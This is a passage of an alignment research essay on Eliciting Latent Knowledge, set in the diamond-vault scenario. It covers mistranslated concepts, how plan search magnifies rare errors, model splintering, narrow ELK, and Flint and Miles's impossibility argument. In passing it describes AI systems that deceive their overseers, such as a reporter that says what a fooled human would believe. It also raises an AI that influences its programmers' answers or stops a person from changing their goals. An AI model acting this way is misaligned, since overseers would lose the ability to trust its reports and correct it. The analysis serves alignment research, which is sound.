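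This is a strong argument about the meaning of the word. A capable AI would probably know that the owner wants the actual diamond, so much of the older discussion, which imagined programmers defining diamonds by hand, seems dated. But we had already described the situation to the model in human terms, telling it that thieves had taken the diamond and that the picture was fake. The AI in the vault starts with its own predictions, which nobody has described in words.

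Learning from human writing also makes the wrong answer easier to produce. Many stories have characters who fall for tricks, so a model that predicts stories well must be able to predict what a deceived person would say. That ability is much of what a human simulator needs.

How serious this is depends on the kind of AI. With a separate predictor and reporter, as in the ELK report, the reporter can be fluent in English and still misinterpret the predictor. If a single language model does both jobs, Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that it uses some of the same representations to reason and to report. That should make honest reports easier to get, at least about things the model has reasoned through explicitly.

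*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use what models already understand about human judgement. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is, from poor to excellent. After training, they ask it to behave as though an ideal evaluator were watching. A model that understands why better evaluators give better answers might extend the pattern correctly to an ideal one. A model could instead learn that a better evaluator is one with more cameras, and would then still report a diamond whenever all the cameras showed one.

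## How exact the translation has to be

A language model has the concept roughly right if it outputs that the diamond is gone when someone describes the fake picture. Whether that is good enough depends on how the AI uses the concept. An owner who consults a translator once a week can tolerate an occasional mistake, but the same mistake could be disastrous in an AI that searches through thousands of plans for the highest-scoring one.

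### What a hard search does to small errors

Taylor was quite pessimistic about any AI that plans with a translation map φ, because the map has to be very powerful and reliable. It has to handle abstract concepts such as autonomy as well as physical objects such as diamonds, and any uncertainty about φ becomes uncertainty about U_AI, the function the AI maximises.

The search itself makes matters worse. Suppose φ is wrong about one plan in a thousand, translating its result as "diamond here" for certain when the diamond will be gone. The best honest plan keeps the diamond with probability 0.9. An AI that compares n plans will choose a mistranslated one if there is even one among them, so

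P(the AI chooses a mistranslated plan) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If the translation φ is wrong about one plan in a thousand, the chance that it is wrong about at least one plan is about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. To keep this chance below 1% with 10,000 plans, φ could be wrong about only one plan in a million. This assumes that errors are independent and always make a plan look better than it is. Errors that make a plan look worse do less harm, because the AI just passes over that plan.

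Taylor didn't think any of her models would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence. The most powerful ones required researchers to essentially solve cognitive science and build what she called an overpowered map.

### Boundaries that depend on values

All this assumes that each plan has a correct translation. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky argued that redefining a concept in new terms can be a value judgement. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, so whether it counts as carbon depends on the diamond maximiser's values.

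His other example was the chimpanzee. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would be taking a side in that disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

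Yudkowsky suggested that researchers might separate these edge cases from the more formal problem of how a goal about carbon would carry over if carbon had only one isotope. For the edge cases, he thought the AI should ask its programmers rather than maximise an average over the possible meanings. But the AI would need to know who its programmers are, and its concept of a programmer might break down too. The AI might also try to influence their answer. He therefore wanted it to treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact that its later actions can't change.

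Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. On ordinary evenings, the diamond is on the screen, on the stand and available for the owner to sell, so the owner needs only one concept for all three. With the fake picture, the screen shows a diamond, but there is none on the stand or for the owner to sell. If the diamond is moved to a bank, the owner can still sell it, though it is no longer on the stand.

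Splintering also happens without any new physics. The organisers of a paragliding event divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid local licence. The organisers could reasonably have extended their categories in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. Some splits are easier. Almost everyone would agree that a picture of a diamond is no substitute for the diamond, so a translator could get (c) right without settling anything about chimpanzees.

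### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues asked for this more modest ability, noting that people understand what it means for a camera to show something other than what is in the room. That question is about the outside world, so nobody has to decide whether the AI is "lying" or what it is trying to do. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, one participant described the right answer as roughly what people would say if the sensors were working as intended. For the diamond, this participant didn't think finding the answer required further deliberation. The participant wanted such answers soon because the world may become strange much faster than people can understand it.

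Two examples show how exact this standard requires the translation to be. Suppose someone asks whether their chair is still in the study. If a thief has swapped it for a perfect copy, the answer is no, even though the owner can't see any difference. If a restorer has replaced the legs one year and the seat the next, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair. The modest view does not require an answer to that, and the AI can describe the repairs instead. Or suppose an eighteenth-century doctor asks how much miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease, is in a hospital ward. Nothing in a modern model of the world corresponds to miasma, so the question has no correct translation. But the doctor can also ask whether patients who sleep in the ward will fall ill, and that question has a clear answer.

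The same approach helps with the bank. The AI can tell the owner that the diamond is in the bank, that the stand is empty and that the owner can collect the diamond on Monday, and let the owner decide whether this counts as "diamond here".

Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of ELK, and it misses some serious dangers. It can reveal that the happy people on the screen are dead, even if nobody understands how the deception works, but it cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. For example, someone could slowly change the owner's values through conversations that each seem harmless.

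### Leaving the larger questions to later people

People also want more from the future than safe diamonds. Christiano and colleagues proposed that an AI could pursue these larger goals using only narrow questions, by leaving the difficult judgements to people who have had more time to think.

The process starts with someone today, such as the owner, using the AI to look at many possible versions of tomorrow. They ask narrow questions about each, such as whether the people in it have enough to eat and whether anyone has shot them. They then choose the person from tomorrow they would most trust to make the next decision, often their own future self. That person chooses someone from the day after, and so on. After many steps, the chain reaches people who have had time to learn, argue and change their minds. Those people judge which futures are good, and the AI aims for the futures it predicts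 they will approve of.

The AI does not need to predict these judgements in any detail. Until people work out what they want, it can keep them safe and acquire influence for them to use later however they choose. Christiano and colleagues expected this to work if the AI is as smart as any hostile AI it competes with, has a basic understanding of people and answers questions about predicted futures honestly. A hostile AI also has to plan for a long series of its own successors, so they hoped that reasoning about such a series would not put the helpful AI at a disadvantage.

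The chain also depends on each person in it being basically reasonable, and on their small errors not adding up to a large one. Christiano and colleagues reasonably considered this risk inevitable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. But ordinary life doesn't usually include a powerful AI that would benefit from steering those choices. An AI might find it easier to make future people happy with a bad result than to achieve a good one. To prevent this, the proposal has people from one possible future judge a different one, so that making the people in a world easy to please doesn't improve that world's score.

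Outsiders could still manipulate the chain. Christiano and colleagues imagined a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to decide five years later that paperclips are wonderful. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the person, so asking narrow questions will not expose the trick. But the person could have seen many other advertisements and had no strong preference beforehand about which to see. If 999 out of 1,000 would have left the person indifferent to paperclips, the AI can give little weight to the one that didn't, even without knowing how that advertisement works.

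But unusual outcomes can also arise without manipulation. Suppose most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and only ordinary air keeps them sane. An average over all the mixtures would then favour the conclusions of mad people. The proposal therefore lets the AI override the average when one situation is especially close to the conditions people are adapted to. It is less clear how to treat someone who changes their mind for a good reason after reading a rare book, since the average would discount that change too.

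The averaging also requires the AI to say what would have happened if other agents had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues thought this might remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. They offered the idea as their current best guess, and thought it plausible enough that researchers should not dismiss a method just because it can't recognise subtle manipulation. That seems reasonable. The proposal gives some hope that narrow answers could be enough, but it relies on several methods that nobody has worked out.

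### Extending a concept without limit

The modest view assumes that a translator can go somewhat beyond the cases people understand and then stop. In a response to the ELK report, Alex Flint and Robert Miles argued that a translator with a safety guarantee could not easily do this. Their argument starts from five premises:

| Premise | Example in the vault |
|---|---|
| Every case under consideration has a true yes-or-no answer | The diamond is either in the vault or not |
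| People can recognise a set of easy cases and answer them perfectly | Plans that use only one of the vault's devices |
| The translator is safe, so it never says yes when the truth is no | It may miss a diamond but never invents one |
| The translator is helpful, so it says yes in at least one case outside the easy set | It recognises that the diamond is safe under some plan with two devices |
| Researchers can always find a suitable predictor as the easy set grows | Some simple rule can read a safe and helpful answer from the predictor's internal values |

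Because the translator's yes answers are always correct, researchers can add its new yes cases to the easy set. They can then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and find a translator that answers yes in still more cases. They keep all the translators and accept a yes from any of them. If the fifth premise holds, this process can stop only when the easy set includes every case. Flint and Miles did not prove that it would ever reach that point, but they found no formal contradiction in the idea.

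Flint and Miles found the result very strange. In Flint's favourite example, a robot surgeon plans to turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All the dog's organs would work, but it would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would not matter to anyone. So a translator apparently needs information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds to extend the concepts "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" correctly. A translator that gives no answer in such cases also needs this information, to separate mirroring a dog, which matters, from turning it around, which does not. But its training data contained only answers to factual questions. Flint and Miles asked where the information about values could have come from, and concluded that such a translator is probably impossible.

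They meant this as an argument against a guarantee based on a limited set of easy cases. They saw no reason to doubt that researchers could find human concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece, or that ordinary machine learning works.

Commenters raised several objections. One was that translators could keep improving forever without improving much. Suppose a translator can tell whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, but only if they are short. A second translator could delete one blank space from the end of a slightly longer essay and pass the rest to the first. Each new translator could handle one more blank space, but none would be better at recognising astrology. Flint agreed, and suggested requiring each translator to solve some fixed share of the remaining cases.

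Another objection was that no translator can be completely certain. If each round has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, 100 rounds have only a 37% chance of being error-free. Flint suggested combining translators that use different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, but a commenter replied that their errors might not be independent. If the translators were human simulators, for example, a theft that fooled people on every sensor would make them all wrong at once.

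Flint agreed with commenters that repeated rounds cannot add information to the original labels, and this intuition was the main motivation for the argument. But he didn't think it settled the question, because nobody knows how much can be inferred from those labels. The rounds might just be a slow way of working out what the labels already implied.

The objection closest to ARC's view was that the meaning of "every case" changes during the argument. The first premise leaves out cases without a clear answer, but the puzzle about values comes from cases where the concept is in doubt. A commenter suggested that a translator could answer "ambiguous" in those cases, and the AI could choose a plan where the answer is clearly yes. Flint replied that recognising the ambiguous cases requires knowledge of people's values, as the mirrored dog shows. He accepted that asking "Will the dog be able to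 eat?" would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of asking it.

The fifth premise is the easiest one for a defender of the modest view to deny. A translator that learns from plans with one device and works for plans with up to ten would be very useful, even if no predictor allowed it to handle eleven. In reply to a similar suggestion, Flint said that a translator with no guarantee of going further could just memorise its training data. That is true, but the argument requires progress from every starting point, when the owner needs only some progress beyond the easy cases.

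The claim that the data contain no information about values is also doubtful. It may be true of the labels, but the predictor has learned about a world with people in it, and an AI that does IRL has watched what they do. If someone feeds a dog every day, the AI has good evidence that the dog's ability to eat matters. This could help a translator decide when to stop, although the AI would need at least a partial translation to use the evidence.

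Flint and Miles hoped their argument might lead to a formal impossibility result, but did not find one. Friedl (2026) has since proved a related theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It shows that no training method that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings, as ARC's penalties on reporters do, or methods that usually work but come without a guarantee.

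### Which inferred goals can wait

If the modest view is right, an AI that learns from behaviour can already serve many everyday goals. Taylor noted that the choice of planner affects which goals the AI infers. If the planner describes someone who breaks a large goal into smaller ones, the AI will tend to learn large goals, such as getting a job, whereas a planner that describes more direct pursuit of a goal will tend to lead it to learn small ones, such as filling in an application. A narrow translator is enough for this small goal because there is a clear answer to whether the application has reached the employer.

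But small goals change, and an AI pursuing today's goal has a reason to stop the person from changing it. It might keep sending applications after the person has decided to go back to college. Taylor suggested that the AI should instead aim for whatever the person wants at each moment. She also hoped it would learn that people want to keep their autonomy, including the freedom to change their goals. Christiano replied that people don't lock their own goals in place, so any model that predicts their behaviour well should already reflect that.

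An AI can't yet fully act on other inferred goals. It might correctly infer that someone cares a great deal about helping people in danger. It can act on this when a hiker is stranded on a mountain, but it can't work out from this alone how much to do for a stranded chimpanzee. Similarly, it might learn that someone values fairness and still have no clear way to apply the idea to an arrangement nobody has imagined. On the modest view, the AI should describe such cases and leave the decision to people, now or later in the chain.

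The case of the fake picture can't be put off in this way, because whether the diamond is in the vault has a clear answer. If the assumptions of the earlier calculation hold, an AI that compares 10,000 plans to protect the diamond still needs a map that is wrong about at most one plan in a million.
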